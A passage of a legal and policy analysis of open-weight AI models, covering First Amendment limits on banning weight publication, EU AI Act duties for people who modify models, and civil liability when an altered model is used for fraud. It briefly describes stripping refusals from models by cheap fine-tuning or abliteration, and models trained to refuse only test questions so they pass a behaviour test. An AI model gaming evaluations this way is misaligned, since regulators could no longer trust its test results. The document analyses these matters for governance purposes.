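Any American rule against publishing weights will face a challenge under the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a rule that blocks publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If weights are speech, a requirement to get approval before posting them is a prior restraint.

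The argument for treating model weights as speech starts with court rulings on encryption software. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, needed a licence to publish a program he had written. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. It reasoned that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to one another. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

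These victories were narrower than people often suggest. The California court agreed to rehear Bernstein's case before more judges, which cancelled the panel's ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. The *Junger* court left open whether the government's security interests justified the restriction. Both rulings also addressed source code, and the California panel expressly left undecided the status of object code, the version that a machine runs and few people can read.

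Gun blueprints are a closer comparison in some ways, because they are dangerous in the hands of people who don't understand them. In 2013 a Texas company, Defense Distributed, posted files that let anyone print a plastic pistol. The State Department told it to take them down under weapons export rules, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The company sued, arguing that the files were speech. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the rules while the case continued, because it thought the possible harm to national security outweighed the harm to the company. It didn't decide whether the files were speech.

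A developer that wants to publish Alder can build on these cases, because the model's weights are information that other people study and improve, and the government would be stopping the developer from sharing them. An essay in Lawfare goes further and argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they model expressive activity and are made out of human expression. On that view, a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American constitutional law, which requires the government to show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The essay concedes that the point is contestable and that regulation would still be possible.

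Rozenshtein (2024) replies in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function primarily as instructions for a machine. Somebody who opened Alder's file would see 70 billion numbers and learn nothing from reading them. A training program adjusted those numbers to improve the model's predictions, and the developer didn't choose them to convey a message.

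The law protects music even though nobody can read a music file, so the fact that nobody can read a file of weights doesn't settle the question. But unlike a music file, which reproduces a song somebody composed, Alder produces answers nobody composed to questions its developer never saw. This difference seems more important than readability, and it favours Rozenshtein. Research is the best counterexample. Scientists use software to learn from weights, and a scientist who publishes an altered model to demonstrate a finding about refusals is communicating something. A rule might be constitutional for most publishers but unconstitutional when applied to that scientist.

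Courts may well avoid choosing between the two positions. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York considered a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. It held that the code was speech, but it applied a more lenient test because the law in question targeted what the code did. The court upheld the law, finding that it served a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and didn't burden much more speech than necessary.

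Under that approach, much would depend on how Congress wrote the rule. A rule covering models that tests show give meaningful help with biological weapons would target what the models can do, and the government could point to evidence of harm. A rule covering every open-weight model would be harder to defend because it would burden thousands of harmless releases. A ban on publishing models that "answer offensive questions" would be the weakest, because it would depend on what a model writes. A definition based only on whether a model refuses requests might have a similar problem. Scientific papers about how to train or alter a model would have much stronger protection than weights under any of these legal tests, so a ban on publishing weights would not stop people from publishing the methods.

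The First Amendment may also limit bans on foreign models. Zhipu has no constitutional right to publish from Beijing, but Americans have some right to receive what foreigners publish. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it in writing. American users could make the same argument against a ban on downloading Chinese weights, though a court would first have to accept that weights are speech. The government would cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Court let Congress force the sale of a Chinese-owned app because of the data it collected on Americans. That precedent would help the government less with weights than with apps, because a model running on a laptop that never goes online collects no data for China.

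### A licensing scheme that could survive in court

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any regime that licenses them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible because if Congress omits the protections and a court later decides that weights are speech, the court could strike down the whole scheme, perhaps just after the regulator has used it to block a dangerous model. If weights turn out not to be speech, developers will have had a fairer procedure than the Constitution required.

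The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. A censor must decide quickly. To ban a film, it must go to court itself and prove its case, and the court must also decide quickly. Later cases added that officials need clear standards, so that they can't refuse permission to people they dislike.

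Applied to weights, Vagle's advice would require a published list of the capabilities that block a release, a deadline, written reasons, and a regulator that carries the burden of proof. Existing measures and proposals vary in how closely they follow it. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was private, took effect at once and came with no technical evidence, so a similar letter forbidding a company to publish weights would be easy to attack in court. The Senate negotiators' draft would let a company challenge a block in federal court, but apparently leaves it to the company to sue. The sponsors of the SAFE AI draft promise "strong government oversight and due process" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Vagle's advice matters most for the MONITOR Act, because the Act would forbid every release without approval,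 and courts trust that form of restriction least.

The protections would also weaken the scheme. Suppose the regulator has 60 days (an illustrative figure) to decide on Alder, but its testers need 90 to find out what the model can do after hostile retraining. If the law treats a missed deadline as approval, Alder's weights go online and nobody can retrieve them, whereas a film board could at least seize the prints of a film it had wrongly approved. If the law treats a missed deadline as refusal, an understaffed regulator can suppress a model indefinitely by doing nothing.

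One compromise would be to start the review period before training ends, when the developer first registers a model that will exceed the threshold. Most testing could then happen before the developer wanted to publish. The regulator could also ask a court for a short extension if early results were alarming. Proving the regulator's case would still be awkward, because the best evidence that a model helps people make a pathogen is a set of instructions for making one. Courts have procedures for secret evidence, but the developer's experts would need to see enough of it to respond.

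### What other countries publish

In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. This was one of the very few times an American court has approved a prior restraint on national security grounds. But the order bound only the magazine, and the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information.

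A ban on publishing model weights would bind companies within the country's reach, but it would not recall copies that people had already downloaded, and a developer elsewhere could publish a similar model the following week. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented at all. A government could implement one within its own country, at least against large companies, but the effect on what people can download depends on who else is publishing.

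At present that is mostly China. National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and are the basis of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese developers. Sanctions could stop Americans from doing business with a Chinese developer such as Moonshot, but the main sanctions law doesn't let the president block the import of "informational materials", such as publications and films. Courts would also have to decide whether weights qualify. Even under sanctions, Moonshot could keep publishing weights for people outside the United States.

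China's government may restrict its developers for its own reasons. In July 2026 its Ministry of Commerce was reportedly discussing export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, possibly including limits on sending model weights abroad, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. At about the same time, though, President Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in a speech. By October there was a proposal for new export controls. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants to show it can cut off the supply of open models but isn't doing so now.

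If both governments required approval for their countries' most capable models, the requirement would cover nearly all the developers that matter most today. They wouldn't need a treaty, since each could act in its own interest, but each would worry that the other was approving too much. Developers in France and elsewhere could still publish, although they would need time to catch up.

An American ban on its own would achieve much less. It would delay access to a capability only if the blocked model were ahead of every open-weight model published abroad, and the House committees found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative to the Chinese models. As of December 2026, such a ban would mainly block models that are weaker than the ones people can already download. The ban would become valuable if an American company decided to publish the weights of a model close to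 its best closed one. It would then delay access by roughly as many months as a foreign developer needed to match that model.

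## What duties fall on people who remove safeguards and republish?

As of December 2026, someone who removes a language model's safeguards and publishes the result usually takes on no special legal duties. AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly apply to people who use a great deal of computing power for training, and removing refusals takes very little. Some licences forbid harmful uses, but developers can rarely enforce them. Criminal law can apply to someone who modifies a model for a particular crime, but most unguarded models are not made for one.

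### Open-weight developers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is its "provider", wherever that company is based. A provider must document the model for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, and appoint a representative in the EU if it has no base there. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

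The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the first three duties don't apply to a free and open-source model. Its developer still needs the copyright policy and the summary, because publishing the weights doesn't reveal where the training text came from or whether the developer had the right to use it.

This exemption ends if the model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has it, and the Commission can designate others. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Alder, the invented 70-billion-weight model, took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so its provider would have these duties only if the Commission designated it.

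A provider can try to show that its model isn't among the most advanced, but the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on these duties, rejects the argument that a model has no systemic risk because its developer has added safeguards. This rule is sensible for open weights, since other people can remove the safeguards.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to recall a model from the market. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

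### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify when someone who alters a model becomes the provider of a new one. According to the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the alteration took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

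Modifiers often don't know how much compute training the original model took. If they can't estimate it, the compute threshold for their modification is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other model.

Suppose the original model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, training took 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A modifier who fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens uses 6 × 8 billion × 10 million, or 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold. Under the fallback figure, it would be about 1/70,000.

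A bigger model doesn't change the first ratio, because the number of weights appears on both sides. For any model trained on 15 trillion tokens, including Alder, a modifier would have to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Ten million tokens is a generous estimate for removing refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. Abliteration needs hardly any computing power.

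When someone merges two models, the Commission counts the computing power used to train both towards the total for the resulting model. The guidelines don't settle whether the second model's training also counts as part of the modification. If it does, a merge that takes a few minutes could cross the threshold.

Gomes calls the threshold a regulatory blind spot because the modifications that matter most for safety fall below it. The Commission seems to have been thinking of other modifiers, such as a company that spends heavily to turn one model into a substantially different one. It accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold and says it may change its approach.

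The guidelines leave some room to argue that a small change can count. The underlying test is whether the change is significant, which Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes as a case-by-case assessment. Removing the refusals from a very capable model could plausibly change its systemic risk a great deal. But the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it identifies with the one-third figure. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It is therefore unlikely to pursue someone whose modification falls below that figure.

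Lowering the threshold would also do little for safety unless the original model has systemic risk. A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification. If the modified model is free and open-source and has no systemic risk, the modifier would need only a copyright policy and a summary of those 10 million tokens, neither of which concerns refusals. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must test it and reduce its risks. Even then, the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". This can include giving a model away, but a hobbyist who posts one anonymously may fall outside the Act.

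When the modifier isn't responsible for an altered model, it is less clear who is. The American law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original provider probably is, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark. That exception could cover many modifiers, since they usually publish under their own account names. But it fits badly with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes a provider only after a significant change.

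For models with systemic risk, the Commission could do better by expecting developers to assess their models with the refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, before they publish the weights. This would fit its reasoning about large-scale modifiers. It makes them responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such big changes will affect the risk, but any developer can foresee that someone will remove the refusals.

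### Measuring behaviour instead of computing power

A regulator that wanted to regulate people who modify models could compare how often a model refuses before and after the change. The modified models tested in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* complied with unsafe requests about 61 percentage points more often than the unmodified ones. Size made little difference, and some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion.

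A rule could apply to anyone who publishes a model that complies with harmful requests at least 30 percentage points more often than its parent. If the parent complies with 20% of 50 test requests, two tests of the same model would typically differ by about eight points by chance. A five-point threshold would therefore catch people who had changed nothing that matters. With a 30-point threshold, chance is no longer a serious problem, and most companies that weaken a model's refusals by accident should also fall outside the rule.

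Some harmless edits would still fail the test. A hospital might train a model to answer doctors' questions about fatal doses, which the original model refused to answer. A company that moderates online content might want a model to write examples of threats for training its filters. Both models would fail if the test consisted mainly of questions on those subjects. The regulator could instead fail a model only if its compliance rose across several unrelated subjects. This would exempt the hospital, but it would also exempt someone who removed refusals only for cyberattacks.

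Modifiers could also cheat by training the altered model to refuse only the test questions. Keeping the questions secret would prevent this, but honest modifiers then couldn't check whether the rule applied to them. That uncertainty would be unfair if the penalty were prison, but tolerable if they only had to label the model.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, propose a suitable label, a "safety card" that would name a model's parent models, explain where its safety behaviour came from and report its safety test results. Someone who modifies a model could fill one in with little effort. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the top 5% of accounts, about 65 accounts, received more than 60% of the downloads, so a regulator wouldn't have to check everyone.

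Like other rules aimed at altered models, a test of this kind would miss those that hardly refused to begin with, such as GLM-5.2.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers of these models must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

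SB 53 wouldn't apply to the person who modified the 8-billion-weight model, even if the original model were large enough. Computing power used for later fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 threshold, but a "frontier developer" is someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power themselves. The modifier used 4.8 × 10^17, about 200 million times less.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. They are similar to California's law and focus on large frontier developers, so neither appears to cover ordinary modifiers. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could ask a developer what happens when someone removes its model's safeguards, but the duties would still fall on the developer.

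An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, dealt with altered models much more directly. The legislature passed it in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

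Below that threshold, the altered version would have counted as a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Before release, the developer would also have had to consider how other people might modify the model.

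| Rule | When a modifier takes on a developer's duties | Compared with the example fine-tune | Who is responsible for smaller changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Above a third of the original training | 500,000 times as much computing | Probably the original provider |
| California's SB 53 | At 10^26 operations of the modifier's own | About 200 million times as much | Nobody in particular |
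| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | At 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | About 60 million times as much | The original developer, if its model was covered |

SB 1047 would have put responsibility on the developer, who is best able to test the model before release, but it would also have made developers answer for strangers' changes. Supporters of open models objected that a developer can't control what people do with a published file. "Reasonable care" is less demanding than a guarantee, but for a very capable model it might have meant not publishing the weights. The bill would not have affected Alder, which is far below its threshold. Newsom made a related criticism in his veto message, that the bill would have regulated the largest models even though smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

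### What licences forbid

Developers can use their licences to impose duties on people who modify their models, but most don't. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licences. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with a model.

Under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, a modifier who removes a model's refusals and republishes it generally breaks no term and gives the developer no grounds to sue, provided the required notices stay in place. Adding a separate use policy may not change this, because Chae and colleagues argue that the licence often overrides it. Alibaba has such a policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but it publishes them under permissive licences and doesn't mention the policy in their descriptions.

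Some developers write the restrictions into the licence instead, as Meta does for its Llama models. Such licences can also require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions on the next person. In principle, the terms then bind Alder's modifier, repackager and user.

In practice, licence terms are a weak way to bind people who republish a model. A licence is mainly a permission to use something protected by copyright, and copyright requires a human author. A training program sets a model's weights, so courts may decide that they are not protected by copyright. The developer would then have to rely on contract law, which binds only people who have agreed to the terms. American courts have been sceptical of terms behind a link that users never had to open. Somebody who downloads a compressed copy from a third party may not know that the original licence existed.

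The developer also has to find out about the breach and want to act on it. Suing an anonymous hobbyist would cost far more than the developer could recover. A fraud victim usually can't enforce the licence, because the victim isn't a party to it. Licences are more useful against established companies, which have lawyers, assets and a reputation to protect.

European law slightly discourages developers from forbidding the removal of safeguards. To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, a licence must let anyone modify the model freely. The Commission allows narrow restrictions on dangerous uses, and lets developers verify users' identity before a download if they don't discriminate unfairly. A developer could therefore ban the use of Alder to attack hospitals and keep the exemption, but would probably lose the exemption if it banned people from removing Alder's refusals.

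This shouldn't deter the developers of the most capable models, because a model with systemic risk doesn't get the exemption anyway. They more likely choose permissive terms for commercial reasons. Businesses prefer a model they can adapt without asking a lawyer, and a developer that wants its model to become a standard has little reason to discourage them.

### Tools made for a crime

A legislature can make it a crime to create or supply a tool for a particular purpose, rather than regulate everyone who alters a model. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does this for child sexual abuse images. It makes it an offence "to make or adapt a thing" for creating such images or helping to create them, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so a file of weights qualifies. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

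The official text still marks this offence as not yet in force. The offence has defences for people who received the tool without asking for it and didn't keep it for long, and for people who had no reason to suspect what it was. There are separate defences for the police, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the online safety regulator. A hosting company isn't guilty if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes it promptly after finding out.

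According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), the offence targets people who optimise models to produce abuse images, not AI developers whose models others misuse. Offenders have trained models on large collections of abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online, discovered a page linking to models of 128 named victims. The purpose of such a model isn't difficult to prove, because the training data shows it. A general image model would not normally count as "made or adapted" for abuse, even if someone could misuse it that way.

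The same Act makes it an offence to make or supply tools that produce fake intimate images of people. The offence has been in force since 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years. It applies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use, so prosecutors don't have to prove what the defendant was thinking. The government describes this as strict liability in its human rights memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (Home Office and Ministry of Justice, 2026).

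Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making such images without consent. An app developer with good filters might be able to prove this, but someone who had deliberately removed an app's filters would find it very hard.

The European Union has gone further with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which adds a ban on AI systems that generate child abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. It covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as general ones if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent them.

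This ban comes closer than the rest of the AI Act to imposing a duty on people who modify models. It has no threshold for computing power, so a company that strips the safeguards from an image generator and puts it on the market could break the law after a few minutes' work. But the ban applies to AI *systems*, and a file of weights with no program around it may count only as a model. The ban also excludes results that require "significant technical modification", which protects the original developer when somebody else removes the safeguards. It isn't clear whether removing them with an automated tool counts as significant, because the edit may be technically sophisticated but takes the person running the tool almost no effort.

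### Could a similar offence cover text models?

Offences like these work fairly well for images because the image is itself illegal or abusive. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to create a picture of child abuse. But banks pay people to write phishing emails and attack code, and novelists can describe a poisoning. An offence for text models would usually have to refer to a crime that someone commits later with the text.

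British law already has offences of this type. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is a crime to make, adapt or supply a program or data intending that someone will use it for hacking. The Fraud Act 2006 has a similar offence for tools made for fraud, with a maximum sentence of ten years. A person who trained a chatbot to write scam messages and sold it to fraudsters could probably be convicted without a new law on AI.

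Neither Act is a good fit for a modifier who publishes Alder with the description "answers everything". The modifier may have no particular use in mind, and can point to fiction, privacy or research. The Computer Misuse Act also covers people who supply a tool *believing* it is likely to be used for hacking. A modifier whose model has been downloaded thousands of times might well believe that at least one user is likely to hack with it, but so might the developer of any capable programming model. Interpreting the offence that broadly would make ordinary security tools illegal too.

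A new offence could apply to anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a language model for use in listed serious crimes. It would use the reasonable-person test from the law on fake intimate images. A court would look at the model's name, its training data, where the modifier advertised it and what tests they published. The table compares this offence with the one-third rule and with a behaviour test that requires a 30-point rise across several subjects.

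| Altered version of Alder | One-third rule | Behaviour test | Purpose offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed, described as "answers everything" | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Trained on ransomware and advertised to criminals | Not covered | Not covered if it still refuses other requests | Covered |
| Trained by a hospital to discuss fatal doses | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
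| Trained on 6 trillion more tokens of ordinary text | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The purpose offence gives the most sensible results for the last three models, but it doesn't cover the most common kind of unguarded model. A legislature could widen it by copying the EU's approach and requiring reasonable safeguards in every text model. Because no safeguard reliably lasts in open-weight models, this requirement could become a ban on publishing capable ones, depending on what courts considered reasonable.

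The hardest cases are models specialised for hacking, which both criminals and security testers want. A defence of reasonable steps would be useful here. A company that supplied such a model only to customers it had verified as security testers could rely on the defence, but someone who posted the same weights for anyone to download could not. This would restrict the distribution of these models without making it illegal to build them. Independent researchers who share their work openly would need a separate exception.

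A new offence may be best suited to biology. Few people would collect the specialised text needed to restore knowledge that a developer had filtered out unless they meant to use it, so collecting the text would be good evidence of their purpose. An exception for authorised laboratories would cover most people with a legitimate reason to collect it.

If an offence depends on a modifier's purpose, modifiers have a reason to hide that purpose. The seller of a hacking model can rename it a "research assistant", and prosecutors would then need the training data or private messages to prove their case. They would also have to find the seller, who may be using a false name. The UK's two image offences cover British nationals and companies acting abroad, but not foreign modifiers who publish from another country.

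## Who is liable when an unguarded model is used to do harm?

Someone who uses an unguarded model to commit fraud is liable to the victim. It is much less certain whether the victim can also recover money from the people who built, altered, hosted or rented out the model. No court appears to have decided a case about an unguarded open-weight model, so lawyers reason from general law on negligence and defective products, and from a few lawsuits about chatbots and social media.

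### One fraud and five possible defendants

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of Alder, the invented 70-billion-weight model. An anonymous person removes its refusals and uploads the result to a hosting platform. A company runs the altered model and sells access to it. One of the company's customers uses it to write emails and phone scripts that imitate a bank's fraud department, and a retired teacher who believes them transfers $60,000.

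The teacher's claim against the customer is simple. The teacher must prove that the customer knowingly lied and that the teacher lost the money by believing the lie. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the scripts. The hard part is finding the customer while there is still money to recover.

Claims against the other four would mostly be for negligence, which in the United States is mainly a matter of state law. The teacher must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions for people in the teacher's position), broke it, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The teacher's kind of loss is already a problem, because American courts readily compensate people for injuries and damaged property but are reluctant to make a careless stranger pay for purely financial losses. Someone injured in an attack that a criminal planned with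 the altered Alder wouldn't face this obstacle.

To prove causation, the teacher must show that the fraud would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The customer might have used another model or written the scripts without help. This is the marginal risk problem again, except that the victim now has the burden of proof. If the company kept no record of requests, the teacher may not even be able to prove that Alder wrote the scripts.

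The loss must also be a foreseeable result of the carelessness. Defendants will argue that the customer's crime broke the chain of causation. Courts often accept this argument when the crime was deliberate, but they usually reject it if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's act careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can be liable if an intruder gets in and attacks a tenant.

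| Defendant | What the teacher must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | A deliberate lie that cost the teacher money | Finding the customer and the money |
| Company selling access | It should have checked or monitored customers, and doing so would have prevented the fraud | Courts rarely find a duty to protect strangers from financial loss |
| Modifier | Publishing the altered model was careless, or the modifier meant to help fraudsters | Anonymity |
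| Hosting platform | It should have removed the model, and removal would have stopped this customer | Section 230, and copies elsewhere |
| Developer | Publishing the weights was careless, given what others would do with them | Several other people's choices came in between |

### The company and the modifier

The company that sold access is probably the easiest defendant to blame after the customer. It chose an altered model, had an account for the customer, could have read the requests, and was the last party able to refuse.

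*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a formula that courts sometimes use to judge negligence. A defendant is negligent if the probability of harm multiplied by its size exceeds the cost of preventing it. Suppose one in a thousand of a company's customers commits a $60,000 fraud. The expected loss is $60 per customer, so an identity check that deterred a tenth of those frauds would save $6 per customer. If the check costs $2 per customer, the company is negligent under this formula if it skips it.

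The company's best defense is that it owed the teacher no duty of care. American courts generally hold that a bank owes no such duty to strangers whom its customers defraud, even though a bank knows its customers far better than a seller of AI access does. A court could treat the company differently because banks don't advertise accounts with the safeguards removed, but the teacher would be asking it to extend the law.

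The modifier deliberately removed a precaution, which makes carelessness easier to show. A court can order the platform to hand over the uploader's details, but those may be just a disposable email address. Even a modifier the teacher can identify may live abroad or have no money.

The teacher could also accuse the modifier, the company or the platform of aiding the fraud. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued social media companies for letting the group use their services. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the companies had offered the same service to everyone and had not consciously taken part in the attack. A modifier who publishes Alder with the description "answers everything" could rely on this reasoning, but a modifier who advertises it to scammers would find it much harder to do so.

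### Does Section 230 protect the platform?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The modifier provided the altered weights, and the teacher's complaint is that the platform failed to take them down. Courts generally regard decisions about what to remove as a publisher's decisions, so the platform has a strong defence, which it would probably keep even if somebody had warned it about the model. Under European law, by contrast, a host can lose its protection once it knows that content is illegal.

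It would often be easy to prove that a platform knew about a harmful model it hosted. Gorwa and Veale describe a 2022 case in which a machine-learning researcher, Yannic Kilcher, trained a language model on posts from 4chan's politics forum and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Within three days, the platform's chief executive had publicly criticised the model but suggested it could stay up with more warnings and without its one-click demonstration. Staff later blocked access completely. If a court applied ordinary negligence law, a discussion like that would show that the platform knew what it was hosting.

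The teacher could argue that weights are a product rather than information. Section 230 doesn't protect companies from every claim about how they design their own products. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents whose sons died in a high-speed crash sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed users' speed. In *Nazario v. ByteDance*, a mother whose son died while riding on top of a subway train blamed social media companies' recommendations for his death. A New York trial court let product liability and negligence claims over the algorithms' design proceed, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026).

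These cases are only loosely comparable because they concern features the companies built themselves. A platform that only stores Alder did not design any part of it. The argument for liability is stronger if the platform promotes the altered model, converts it into a more convenient format, or runs it on its own machines.

The company selling access has a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity than the platform. When a customer asks for a script, the company's model writes a new one, so it is hard to argue that somebody else provided the text. The two members of Congress who wrote the law have said they didn't intend it to cover AI-generated text. Courts have not settled the question.

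### Could the developer have foreseen the fraud?

As of December 2026, a developer can hardly claim to be surprised that somebody removed its model's safeguards, because thousands of unguarded models are publicly visible. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, acknowledge the problem in print, and a claimant suing Z.AI would quote them. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) similarly argues that each new hacking incident involving AI agents makes it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable.

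*Operational Agency* (2026) notes that American courts accept a company's internal safety reports as evidence of what it knew, and suggests that "brittle" safeguards could themselves be evidence of too little care. A developer that tests what attackers could do with its model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, therefore produces evidence that a victim can use against it, which gives developers a reason not to test. A developer that doesn't test can still be liable for what it should have known, but the victim has to prove that without the developer's test results.

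Widespread removal of safeguards therefore makes misuse foreseeable in general. This weakens the argument that the crime broke the chain of causation, but it doesn't establish liability. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns, even though such shootings were predictable. The court reasoned that the manufacturers were too far removed from the criminals and had too little control over them. Alder's developer could make the same argument about the customer. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that general foreseeability helps to show that some duty exists but doesn't resolve the harder problem of dividing fault among several parties.

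The teacher must also identify a precaution the developer should have taken. This is probably the weakest part of the claim, because a model that can write a polite business email can also write a fraudulent one, and no known safeguard would reliably withstand the modifier's changes. The only effective precaution would have been to keep the weights private, which would also have denied the model to every honest user. A court might well decide that publishing them was reasonable.

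A victim of a biological attack would have a better case if the developer of a highly capable model had not filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, because filtering is cheap and would have made the attack harder.

The developer could argue that the modifier, as well as the customer, broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers this defence for jailbreaks. It suggests that the developer should have to prove who the user was, that this user jailbroke the model, and possibly that its safeguards were sufficient. It would allow the defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks. By that standard, the developer would have a weak defence if an anonymous modifier had removed Alder's refusals with an automated tool.

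### Is Alder a defective product?

Under product liability, a manufacturer can have to pay if the victim shows that its product was defective, even without proof that the manufacturer was careless. The law firm Anderson Kill explains that a product can be defective because the manufacturer built it incorrectly, designed it badly or failed to give adequate warnings.

A design claim against Alder's developer would face the same problem as the negligence claim. Many states expect the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and nobody has designed a capable open-weight model whose refusals can't be removed. American law also limits a manufacturer's responsibility for misuse or alterations it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, according to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026). That limit would not help Alder's developer much, because the developer could foresee this alteration.

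The nearest case is *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a mother claimed that a chatbot had contributed to her teenage son's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that a federal court in Florida let her product liability claim against the chatbot's developer proceed. The court also let her pursue Google as a component maker, because she claimed that it had helped build its model into the product. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court never decided whether the chatbot was defective. Alder's developer did much less than Google allegedly did, since it published a file and had no dealings with the company that sold access.

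### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

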